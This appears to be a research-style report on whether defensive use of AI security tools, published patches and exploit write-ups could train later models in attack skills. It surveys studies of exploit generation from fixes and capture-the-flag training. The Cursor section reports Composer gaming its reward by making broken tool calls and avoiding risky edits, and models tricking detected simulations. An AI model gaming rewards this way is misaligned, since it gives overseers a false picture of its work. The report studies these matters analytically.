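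HackerOne also promises that Anthropic keeps none of the data it processes for HackerOne. Since June, whether that is true has depended on which model HackerOne uses. If HackerOne used a Fable or Mythos model under the standard terms, the 30-day rule would override the zero-retention agreement. HackerOne could keep its promise by staying with older Claude models or by qualifying for one of the newer arrangements.

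TryHackMe, which teaches security through practical exercises, faced a similar complaint about NoScope, an AI penetration-testing company that it backs. The suspicion had some basis. OffSeq's *Wanted* preserves a copy of a Reddit post, logged on 2 September 2025, in which one of TryHackMe's founders sought a technical co-founder for a penetration-testing startup and offered "an enormous proprietary training dataset" and $1 million in seed money. The founder wrote of capturing the market "with the data TryHackMe has". A later TryHackMe job advertisement, *AI Engineer*, listed experience in training and fine-tuning models as a bonus for applicants who would work on the agent.

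On 25 March 2026 TryHackMe replied that it had "never used TryHackMe user data to train any AI models". It admitted it should have been clearer about NoScope from the start and promised to ask for explicit consent if it ever wanted to use such data to improve a product.

The founder's post is good evidence that TryHackMe thought its data was valuable. It is weak evidence of what the startup later did, because the founder was trying to attract applicants and didn't say whether the dataset consisted of users' sessions or the company's own teaching material. NoScope says that TryHackMe's expertise in "hands-on environments" informs the agent's design. An exercise in which a learner breaks into a practice machine has a clear pass or fail result, which reinforcement learning needs. TryHackMe could therefore supply good training tasks without using any user data, and its denial would still be true.

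### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the published terms and watch for changes, and some small changes are useful to know about. In July, for example, Anthropic's retention page directed readers to a technical white paper on the risks to stored data and the controls that protect it. The current version no longer mentions the paper.

Customers can partly check Anthropic's promises about keeping and reading their data. The company's API rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't meet its requirements, so customers can confirm that it enforces the 30-day retention rule. Eligible organisations can get logs of access to their data, and a customer that stores the monitoring records itself can also see who has opened them.

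Customers have no comparable way to check the promise about training, because they can't search the training data for their own sessions. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* offers outside auditors' reports on its security controls, but data can be stored securely and still be used for training. Terms.Law, which rates Anthropic's published terms on training as more protective than OpenAI's or Google's, warns that its ratings are "not a statement of fact about what any vendor does in practice".

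There are still good reasons to believe the promise to businesses. Breaking it would breach contracts with some of the world's largest banks and technology companies, and a single employee could expose the breach. Those customers also have influence, since their objections got the retention rule softened within three months. So the share of data admitted to training, the first factor in the rough formula, is probably small for large organisations, but it could be much higher for maintainers and independent researchers on consumer accounts. To estimate either share, an outsider would need to know how many defenders use consumer accounts, how many organisations have opted in and how many sessions arrive through the feedback buttons. The published terms don't include these figures.

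## Published fixes and write-ups as a second route

A promise not to train on defenders' sessions doesn't cover what defenders publish afterwards. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, the maintainer normally issues a fix, a public record describes the flaw, and sometimes an article explains how it worked. All of this can end up on the public web, where any AI company can collect it for training.

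### From a private search to a public article

A flaw in the Firefox browser went through every public stage of this route. It is listed as CVE-2026-2796 in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws.

1. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity.
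2. Mozilla fixed the flaw. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see which lines a fix changed.
3. The CVE record gave the flaw a public number and description.
4. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic published *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, which explains in detail how Claude turned the flaw into a working attack.
5. From then on, any developer gathering web pages could pick up the fix, the record and the article. OpenAI was still acquiring data for GPT-6 Astra five months later, though it hasn't said whether these pages were included.

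The article contains less than the sessions behind it. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on hundreds of runs in this work and got two working exploits. A write-up of one success leaves out nearly all the failed attempts, and Mayoral-Vilches considers such failures a valuable part of expert records. But the write-up contains the reasoning that worked, and no customer's privacy setting applies to it.

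Maintainers also publish write-ups. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) discusses flaws that let malicious code escape the restricted process in which Firefox displays web pages. Mozilla says these flaws are very hard to find by fuzzing (feeding a program many automatically generated inputs) and that AI analysis covers this area much better.

### Why a fix reveals the flaw

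Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space meant for 32 characters and never checks the length. The fix adds a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the old and new code can see the added line and work out that a long name causes trouble in every copy that hasn't been updated. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. It also works on software sold without source code, but then they have to compare the compiled programs, which lack the original variable names and comments.

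Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng automated the creation of exploits from patches long before language models, in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible* (2008). Chen and colleagues describe automated methods of that era as precise and effective, but often custom-built and rarely able to handle different types of flaw.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. With its safeguards off, the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour. If it had started when Mozilla published that fix, the exploit would have been ready about 18 days before the repaired browser was released. The researchers tested the exploits on the engine alone, so an attack on the whole browser would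 have taken more work.

The model also built eight exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without source code, for an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft published those fixes after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models weren't recalling them from training.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much having the fix helps an AI agent exploit the flaw. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6, 20 vulnerable programs without source code. It exploited two (10%) when it had only the old version and five (25%) when it also had the repaired one. With so few programs, the size of the effect is uncertain. They ran their main tests through trusted access programmes with safeguards disabled, so their paper is also an example of vetted use leading to a public document about attacks.

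Real attacks don't yet show the same acceleration. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their public record, the median delay from public record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Attackers may not be using these models at scale, or CISA's list may miss their attacks.

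These tests measure what an already trained model can do when given a new fix. That ability is dangerous even without further training. The feedback loop also requires that training on old fixes and write-ups make later models better at handling flaws they have never seen. Ottenheimer argues that models learned to spot bugs from published patches, which implies that such training does help. The Windows result is consistent with this, but it can't show where the skill came from.

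### What training on public records adds

Two lines of research have trained models on public security material and measured the result. One used write-ups in which players in capture-the-flag competitions explain how they solved each challenge. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 6,188 such write-ups. The competition servers were often no longer available, so language models simulated the sessions, generating both the player's steps and the system's responses. The researchers then fine-tuned open Qwen3 models on the resulting 9,464 trajectories.

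The largest of these models, with 32 billion parameters, went from an average score of 22.0% to 33.4% on three sets of hacking challenges. The conference abstract of *Cyber-Zero* reported gains of up to 13.1 percentage points, but the November 2026 revision lowered the figure to 11.4.

Scores mostly rose with more training material. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the challenges, and it scored 58.2% on the easiest test set, slightly below its 60.4% before training. When trained on all the challenges, it scored 73.6%. Gains were smaller on professional-level challenges. Comparing the model's scores before and after training also doesn't isolate the counterfactual gain. Some of the improvement may have come from the models that simulated the sessions.

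Much the same team then had models attempt real, running challenges in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used write-ups only as hints, and had them for 150 of the 658 challenges. The hints raised the models' success rate by up to 64% in relative terms, which gave the researchers more successful sessions to train on. They then deleted the hints from the session records. Fine-tuning on 486 of these records raised scores by up to 9.9 points. A public write-up can therefore improve a model even if none of its text reaches the training set, and searching the final data for copied passages would not reveal its influence.

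Chen and colleagues, most of them at Cisco, used material closer to what defenders publish. They collected about 4,500 public records of security flaws and matched them with exploits from ExploitDB, an open archive. A stronger model cleaned up the exploits and added reasoning, and the team fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the result. They tested it on 68 other flaws, and GPT-5.2 graded each answer out of 26 by comparing it with a known exploit.

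| Type of flaw | Flaws tested | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution (running the attacker's code on someone else's machine) | 46 | 6.58 | 9.38 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 22 | 13.53 | 10.18 |

The first row shows an improvement of about 42.5%, which overstates the gain in attack skill because nobody ran the exploits and the grade includes points for qualities such as clear documentation and avoiding damage to the test system. Accuracy about the flaw and how to reach it rose by only 0.26 points out of 5, less than a tenth of the total gain. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 10.44 on the same flaws without the special training, so using a larger general model raised the score more than the training did. On path traversal flaws, the trained model's performance got worse.

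The competition results are the stronger evidence that public security write-ups can teach attack skills, because the models had to solve the challenges. But all these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. And competition write-ups describe attacks, so the results show little about how much a model could learn from a fix alone.

### How much defenders publish

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to the figures Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, and 629 of them had fixes. The findings had also received 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories, with some flaws having both.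 Many published entries are a single line, but that line often names the function or file at fault.

Even so, this adds little to the public record. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Anthropic's 230 CVE numbers would be about a quarter of one percent of the 2026 total. Less than 3% of the records credit any AI system, but the share found with AI is probably higher because most records don't name the tool. A developer who excluded everything from Anthropic's searches would still have tens of thousands of recent flaws to train on.

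Glasswing partners can add to this material. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic loosened their confidentiality agreements, allowing them to share findings and good practices with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. The practices may matter more than the findings for training, because accounts of how an experienced team directs a strong model through a large codebase are rarer than records of overflow bugs, thousands of which are already online.

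Anthropic will also publish flaws sooner. Until the end of 2026, it gives maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this from January 2027 to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or less if a fix comes sooner. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update. This protects users, but a model trained the following year can still learn from the write-up.

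### Whether to publish less

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Defenders can't judge how urgently they need an update without knowing what it repairs, and other people may find the same flaw while a report sits in a queue. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, asked how many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog attackers would exploit before Anthropic got to them. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Lbath and colleagues cite this case and note that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

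Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US representative, objected to the original Glasswing terms for a similar reason. In a letter quoted by Tech Brew, he wrote that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

Patrick Fussell, who heads the IBM team that simulates attacks for clients, is more worried about detailed write-ups of technique. Using a published technique once took skill and practice, which gave defenders time to respond. Fussell argues that models trained on such write-ups are removing that delay. He still thinks sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm, but he expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups. He concedes that newcomers would then find it harder to learn the trade and that security teams would lose research they use to build detection tools.

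The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different documents. An open-source project can't hide a fix from attackers without also hiding it from the people who need to install it, and a short advisory reveals little beyond the fix itself. A long account of how to build the exploit is easier to withhold, and the competition studies suggest that step-by-step accounts are useful for training. Publishers who want to slow this route would do best to start by withholding those accounts. The benefit would be limited, though, because a strong model can often work out the exploit from the fix.

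### What staff learn from customers

Knowledge can also reach a later model through a developer's employees. Suppose a bank's security team tells Anthropic that Claude keeps missing flaws that involve two programs at once. Anthropic's staff then write 200 practice programs with such flaws and use them in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has probably kept its promise not to train on the bank's data, since none of the bank's code or sessions enters training, but the next model is still better because of what the bank reported.

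Public evidence supports part of this, since a defensive collaboration has produced software for measuring attack skill. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox for their exploit tests partly because Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla had given them "a hardened harness and a grader" to reuse. The harness gives a model its tools and runs its attempts. The grader counted an exploit as successful if it could read a secret file through the vulnerable version of the program but not through the repaired one.

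The same grader could supply the score for reinforcement learning, but Xiao and colleagues describe using it only for testing. Anthropic also built tools to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster. It says the project taught it a great deal about responding to dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't mention new training tasks. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has built training tasks from what defenders told its staff. This is only weakly reassuring, because developers seldom explain where their training tasks come from.

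Tests can also shape a model without becoming training tasks. A team that measures exploit building after each training run can see which changes improve it, and may keep those changes because they improve defensive work too. A developer could learn where its models fail from hired penetration testers as well as from customers, but customers who do defensive work also have experience using the newest model on systems that outsiders can't see.

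## How much records of real use improve a model

No developer appears to have published a controlled test of how much training on defenders' sessions improves a model compared with training on the best substitutes. In the closest measurement, a coding assistant's developer reported gains of 2% to 3% on two signs of user satisfaction after training on live use. Researchers have made small models much better at hacking without any customer data.

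### The CAI Dataset

Alias Robotics collects security workers' sessions more openly than the large AI companies do. The logs from its free agent, CAI, run from March 2025 to May 2026 and contain about 26 million prompts. They cover bank assessments, penetration tests, bug-bounty hunting and work on phones and robots.

Besides the offensive and defensive groups, Mayoral-Vilches labelled 20.1% of the prompts as showing an attacker's intent and 27.5% as business or integration work. A prompt could fall into several groups. Even the defensive group, the smallest, has more than a million prompts.

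About 68,000 of the logs, or three in ten, came from unnamed accounts, typically lab containers and automated runs, so not all of the logs record the expert work that Mayoral-Vilches considers scarce. Restrictions may also prevent some of the material from being used for training. About 41% of the model calls went to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Zhuo and colleagues avoided both companies' models when they generated training data for CTF-Dojo because of restrictions on training with the outputs.

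Mayoral-Vilches doesn't report training any model on the dataset. Alias Robotics' own models did improve while the company was collecting the data. Their scores on 33 hacking challenges rose from 18% for the May 2025 model to 42% that October, 76% in January 2026 and 85% in April, according to the company's *Cybersecurity-specialized LLMs*. But the company doesn't attribute any of the rise to its logs, and competitors' models were improving too. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), which charts the scores up to January, notes that most models were improving rapidly and that the benchmark was showing signs of saturation.

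An earlier comparison is less favourable to specialised data. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of a similar set of challenges, compared with 31% for Alias Robotics' alias1 and 14% for its predecessor. Alias Robotics still advertises its specialised datasets as the remedy for generic models that lack "combat experience". This may be true, but the company has published no measurement that shows it.

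The company offers the dataset only to partner organisations and customers, in planned sets named for 10, 1,000 and 200,000 records. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this makes casual misuse harder, and recommends a procedure for removing passwords, keys and addresses. At least 1,059 sessions contained a real-looking credential, so the procedure matters for privacy. But it does little about the feedback loop, because the records would still contain the attack methods that a model would learn from. A customer could still train a model on the logs and distribute the model without sharing the logs.

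### Expert walkthroughs in Pentest-R1

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, measured what expert records can do. They collected more than 500 walkthroughs of practice systems and split them into about 14,000 steps, each with a thought, a command and its result. The thoughts weren't the experts' own. Another language model made up a plausible one for each command, and people checked it. The team then trained a model with eight billion parameters in three ways:

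- **Copying:** they fine-tuned the model to reproduce the expert's next step.
- **Scoring against the walkthroughs:** the model wrote four versions of the next step, and each earned points for matching the expert's command, with partial credit for a near match. Training favoured the versions that scored above the group's average.
- **Live practice:** the model attempted capture-the-flag challenges, earning a little for each command that worked and much more for capturing the flag.

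The table shows how many tasks each version solved in at least one of three attempts. The counts follow from the reported percentages.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (3.0%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Copying only | 1 (3.0%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Scoring against the walkthroughs only | 3 (9.1%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Live practice only | 3 (9.1%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Scoring against the walkthroughs, then live practice | 8 (24.2%) | 6 (15.0%) |

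Fine-tuning the model to copy the walkthroughs didn't help, but using the same walkthroughs as an answer key did. So a set of records may still be useful even if an attempt at fine-tuning on it fails.

A developer without expert records could still use live practice, so the relevant comparison for the feedback loop is between live practice alone and live practice after the walkthroughs. The model that also used the walkthroughs solved five more tasks out of 33 on one test and two more out of 40 on the other, which is a rough estimate of what the records add. This may overstate their effect, because that model also had more training overall. On AutoPenBench, the share of intermediate steps completed rose only from 30.0% to 33.4%.

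The best version of Pentest-R1, which scored 24.2% on AutoPenBench, was never fine-tuned to copy walkthroughs. Models that had only one of its two kinds of reinforcement learning scored 9.1%. Mayoral-Vilches misreads these results as showing that fine-tuning on walkthroughs is a necessary foundation and that removing it caused the drop.

A model trained to copy sessions may also learn the format of a particular tool, a risk Mayoral-Vilches does acknowledge. A study of 16 test environments found that agents fine-tuned on session records did much worse after small changes to the tools' interface, because part of what they had learned was one tool's format. A developer training on CAI's logs would have to guard against this.

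### Practice data that models make themselves

The 486 sessions behind CTF-Dojo came from two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, which repeatedly attempted public challenges. Zhuo and colleagues kept only successful sessions, at most two per challenge. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them averaged 31.9%, compared with 30.3% and 24.5% for the two models that produced them. A developer can therefore train a better model by selecting good sessions from mediocre ones.

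Scores rose almost in proportion to the number of sessions, which suggests that more sessions would have helped. The team also got more out of each challenge with little extra work. When it randomised details such as file locations and added decoy code, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges instead of 169. But people had written all the original challenges, so the supply of challenges still depended on human work.

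In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) generated the practice systems as well. They studied privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine tries to gain full control of it.

1. A program created practice machines with ten kinds of weakness, varying the passwords, file names and other details.
2. A larger open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, broke into them, and the team kept 2,000 of its successful sessions.
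3. The team fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on those sessions.
4. The small model then practised on freshly generated machines, with a reward for gaining full control and a small bonus for doing it quickly.

On 12 separate test scenarios, the small model's success rate within 20 rounds rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after fine-tuning and to 93.3% after reinforcement learning. (Mayoral-Vilches quotes 95.8%, apparently from an earlier version of the study.) The training cost about $121. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run without this training, so the test can't measure how much extra data might improve the strongest models.

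Fine-tuning worked well here but failed in Pentest-R1. The tasks and models differed, and so did the records. Pentest-R1 used walkthroughs, which are tidy accounts written after the event, while DeepSeek's sessions contained the reasoning it used at the time. When Normann and colleagues trained a small model on the full sessions, it succeeded on 73.2% of unseen practice machines, compared with 56.4% when they removed the reasoning. Training on sessions in which DeepSeek had seen the solution beforehand gave 65.2%. The researchers think the unaided sessions were more useful because they included exploration and recovery from mistakes.

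This supports part of Mayoral-Vilches's argument, since models seem to learn more from full trajectories, which include the search for an answer, than from the answer alone. But a model can generate those trajectories, so the result is much weaker evidence that they have to come from customers.

Practice on generated tasks also has limits. The team deliberately left one kind of weakness out of training, in which the attacker escapes through Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated containers. The trained model succeeded at this in two of ten attempts, while Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model, succeeded in all ten without special training. As the trained model kept practising on the same ten kinds of weakness, its success on unseen machines peaked early and then fell by 3 to 15 points under each of the four reward schemes the team tried. More variety would probably have helped, and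 real systems are one source of it.

### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described in some detail how it trains on live use. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the scoring, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average:

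**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with a better than 25% chance.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mainly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps programmers, and a similar change would help security teams that deal with many false alarms, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code.

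Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains Composer, its agent for larger coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that was circulating by March 2026. In a cycle that takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the model's weights, checks the new version for faults and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

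These are the best public figures for what real use adds, because models like Composer also train in simulated coding environments, so the gains presumably came on top of what simulation had already added. Cursor might still have achieved some of them with more simulation. The post omits the sample size, the margin of error and the number of cycles the gains took. If each round of cycles brought another 2%, the total could become large.

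Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so a model can learn things from live use that it can't learn from a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a higher reward.

Training on live use also taught Cursor's Composer model to avoid bad scores without writing better code. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A security model trained on whether people accepted its patches might likewise learn to avoid the difficult ones.

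Cursor still relies heavily on simulation. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the company built Composer 2.5 by training the open model Kimi 2.5 further on code, then with reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its product.

Defensive programmes would also struggle to collect as much feedback as Cursor. CAI collects about 60,000 prompts a day, while Cursor's Tab handles several thousand times as many requests. Jackson and colleagues found users' reactions so noisy that the model needed large batches of them to improve. A programme with a few hundred security teams might need months to collect a comparable signal, and by then the developer could have released a model that was better for other reasons.

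### When users reward the wrong thing

User feedback can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. People soon complained that it flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company said in May that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

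Tests before the release had missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another DeepLearning.AI summary, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but good results in trials with users persuaded OpenAI to release it. Such trials are bad at catching a fault that people enjoy. This is also a reason for caution about Cursor's drop in dissatisfied messages, though it is harder to get users to keep edits in their code by flattering them.

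A security engineer might give a thumbs up to a patch that is clearly written but leaves a second way in. Running the attack again would expose the mistake, so when a program can check the result, its score is more useful to a developer than the user's rating. Exploits are unusually easy to check, since the attack either gains access or doesn't. Ratings therefore probably add least to a model's ability to write exploits, the skill that matters most for the feedback loop. They would be more useful for teaching a model to write clear reports or judge whether a fix is worth the disruption, which no program can score reliably.

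### Hired experts and written methods

A developer can also pay security professionals to produce records by working on practice systems and writing down their reasoning. The professionals can agree in advance to the records being used for training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that most providers of language models use fixed datasets or paid labellers instead of live feedback. None of the studies above compares records from hired professionals with records from customers, so the quality of this substitute is hard to judge. The professionals' records should be good for teaching general technique but poor for teaching anything that depends on a particular customer's network.

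In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) at SuperIntel call the shortage of real testing records, especially of failures, the main bottleneck in training. They trained their own two security models on tens of thousands of generated examples of attack and defence instead. Their defensive model raised false alarms on 9.7% of harmless code samples, against 15.3% for OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the best general model they tested. However, the company was testing its own product, and it compared the model with competitors rather than with the same model before training, so the generated records may explain only part of the difference.

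The team's most striking result involved no training. Using standard security tools and a generic instruction, Claude found 36 of 118 known flaws in five web applications. It found 83 when given the same tools with detailed procedures that professional testers follow, such as logging in as two different users and checking whether one can see the other's data. Written instructions from experts can therefore greatly improve results without changing the model's weights. A developer who wants better defensive work now may get more from writing down a good tester's method than from collecting thousands of that tester's sessions.

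### What customers' sessions still add

Practice machines usually contain a weakness that somebody put there. A real network might have no serious flaw, or one that depends on a ten-year-old program and a forgotten setting. In CAI's logs, only about 0.7% of the web addresses that Mayoral-Vilches classified belonged to training platforms, and the flaw users mentioned most dated from 2019. A developer who built practice tasks from the latest flaws would underrepresent old systems that defenders still have to protect.

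Customers also know what a flaw means to their organisation. Dahiya and colleagues point out that the same flaw can be more serious at a bank than on a dating site. When the bank's engineer in the earlier example rejects a patch, it might be because the patch would stop payments from an old partner system. A simulated reviewer would have no information about that system unless somebody had supplied it. Such corrections are probably the hardest part of a session to replace, and they mostly train a model to defend better.

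Records of failed attempts are easier to replace than Dahiya and colleagues suggest. They say confidentiality agreements and competition keep these records private, but a model produces its own failed attempts whenever it practises, and Normann and colleagues got useful records of exploration that way for very little money. Human failures may still differ in useful ways, such as when an expert gives up on a promising lead after recognising an unusual system.

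The best reason to think customers' sessions could improve attack skill is that they can reveal kinds of weakness a developer hasn't thought of. Normann and colleagues' model did badly on Docker because its practice machines had never included the Docker escape. If a customer's session exposed such a gap, the developer could write a generator to produce thousands of practice machines with that weakness, without needing thousands of similar sessions. Most of the benefit would then come from a few unusual sessions. A company that trained only on sessions from the small share of customers who opted in could still get much of that benefit, provided some of those customers ran into the unusual cases.

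## Whether learning to defend software teaches attack

Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder plans to repair it or exploit it, so a model that learns to find flaws from defenders also learns part of an attacker's job. It is less clear whether defensive work teaches a model to develop exploits. Anthropic's models have become much better at exploit development without deliberate training on security tasks, so ordinary programming practice seems to help. But no published study appears to have trained a model only on finding or fixing flaws and then measured how well it attacks.

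### The steps that defence and attack share

Security work on a piece of software can involve six steps:

| Step | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Works out what the program does | Does the same |
| Finding a flaw | Looks for places where the program could go wrong | Does the same |
| Confirming it | Shows that some input really triggers the flaw | Does the same |
| Writing a fix | Changes the code and tests the result | Has no need to, but can learn from a published fix |
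| Building a working attack | Sometimes does this to prove that a flaw is serious | Turns the flaw into access or control |
| Chaining attacks | Does this mainly in penetration tests | Combines several weaknesses to get through a network |

When the bank's engineer asks a model to check the payment code, the session covers the first four steps. An attacker also needs the first three, so nearly all of what a model learns from training on those three should transfer to attack.

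Defenders normally have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic's safeguards rely on this difference. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, any user can ask that model to look for flaws in source code, but classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for flaws in compiled programs. The distinction gives less protection to open-source software, because attackers can read its source code too.

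Exploit development also has defensive uses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, partly because it could build an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw was real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noted that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which ones to fix. A developer who wants a better defensive tool therefore has a reason to train it on exploits, and some defenders' records will contain exploits.

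A model can be good at confirming flaws and still be unable to exploit them. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Every model could trigger the flaws, but with the same setup, only Mythos Preview could use any of them to run code of its own choosing, and it did so with 21. Training that improves the first three steps could therefore leave a model's exploit score at zero.

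### How far Opus 5 got without security tasks

Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, as it did with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is much better at programming than Opus 4.8, and on one coding benchmark it came within 0.5% of Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 should have scored near Opus 4.8 on security tests if attack skill required special training, or near Mythos 5 if it followed from coding skill alone.

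Anthropic compared the three models with safeguards off, using four tests:

- **OSS-Fuzz:** the model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. It scores for any memory error it triggers and gets full marks for taking control of the program.
- **Firefox:** the model gets 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the browser and must turn one into an attack that copies a secret file. Each group gets five trials. The test leaves out some of the browser's normal defences.
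- **ExploitBench:** this is the Chrome test that Cheng and colleagues used. It divides exploit development into 16 milestones.
- **CyScenarioBench:** the security company Irregular built these multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, which include defensive monitoring and simulated employees.

The last column of the table shows how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 Opus 5 covered. For full exploits on the Firefox test, the sum is:

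**(52.4 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8) = 43.6 ÷ 79.6 ≈ 55%**

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: average milestones, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
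| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 almost caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws. It also improved a great deal at exploiting them, but it often failed to finish. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 172 of 250 trials and completed the exploit in 13% of those. Of the trials in which they made at least partial progress, Opus 5 completed the exploit in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

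Opus 4.8 found flaws on 38.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, according to the Opus 5 system card. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 gives 61.5%, but Opus 4.8's own card, published in May, lists that as the share on which it found nothing. Even with the 61.5% figure, Opus 5 would have closed 97% of the gap. The CyScenarioBench scores come from nine of the test's challenges. Epoch AI quotes lower scores from the Mythos 5 launch, 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be mixed.

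The counts of full exploits on OSS-Fuzz are small enough for chance to matter. The Firefox gap is more reliable, with 131 full exploits against 221 in the same number of trials. But a model on that test can pick a promising crash from those available, so learning to exploit a few of them reliably could raise its score a lot, and a jump from 8.8% to 52.4% doesn't mean the model became six times as skilled.

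Britain's AI Security Institute found no such gap when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on whole networks. In results that Anthropic reprints, Opus 5 took over a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. Mythos 5 had succeeded in six of ten, according to an institute result that Anthropic published earlier. On a similar network with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had got inside.

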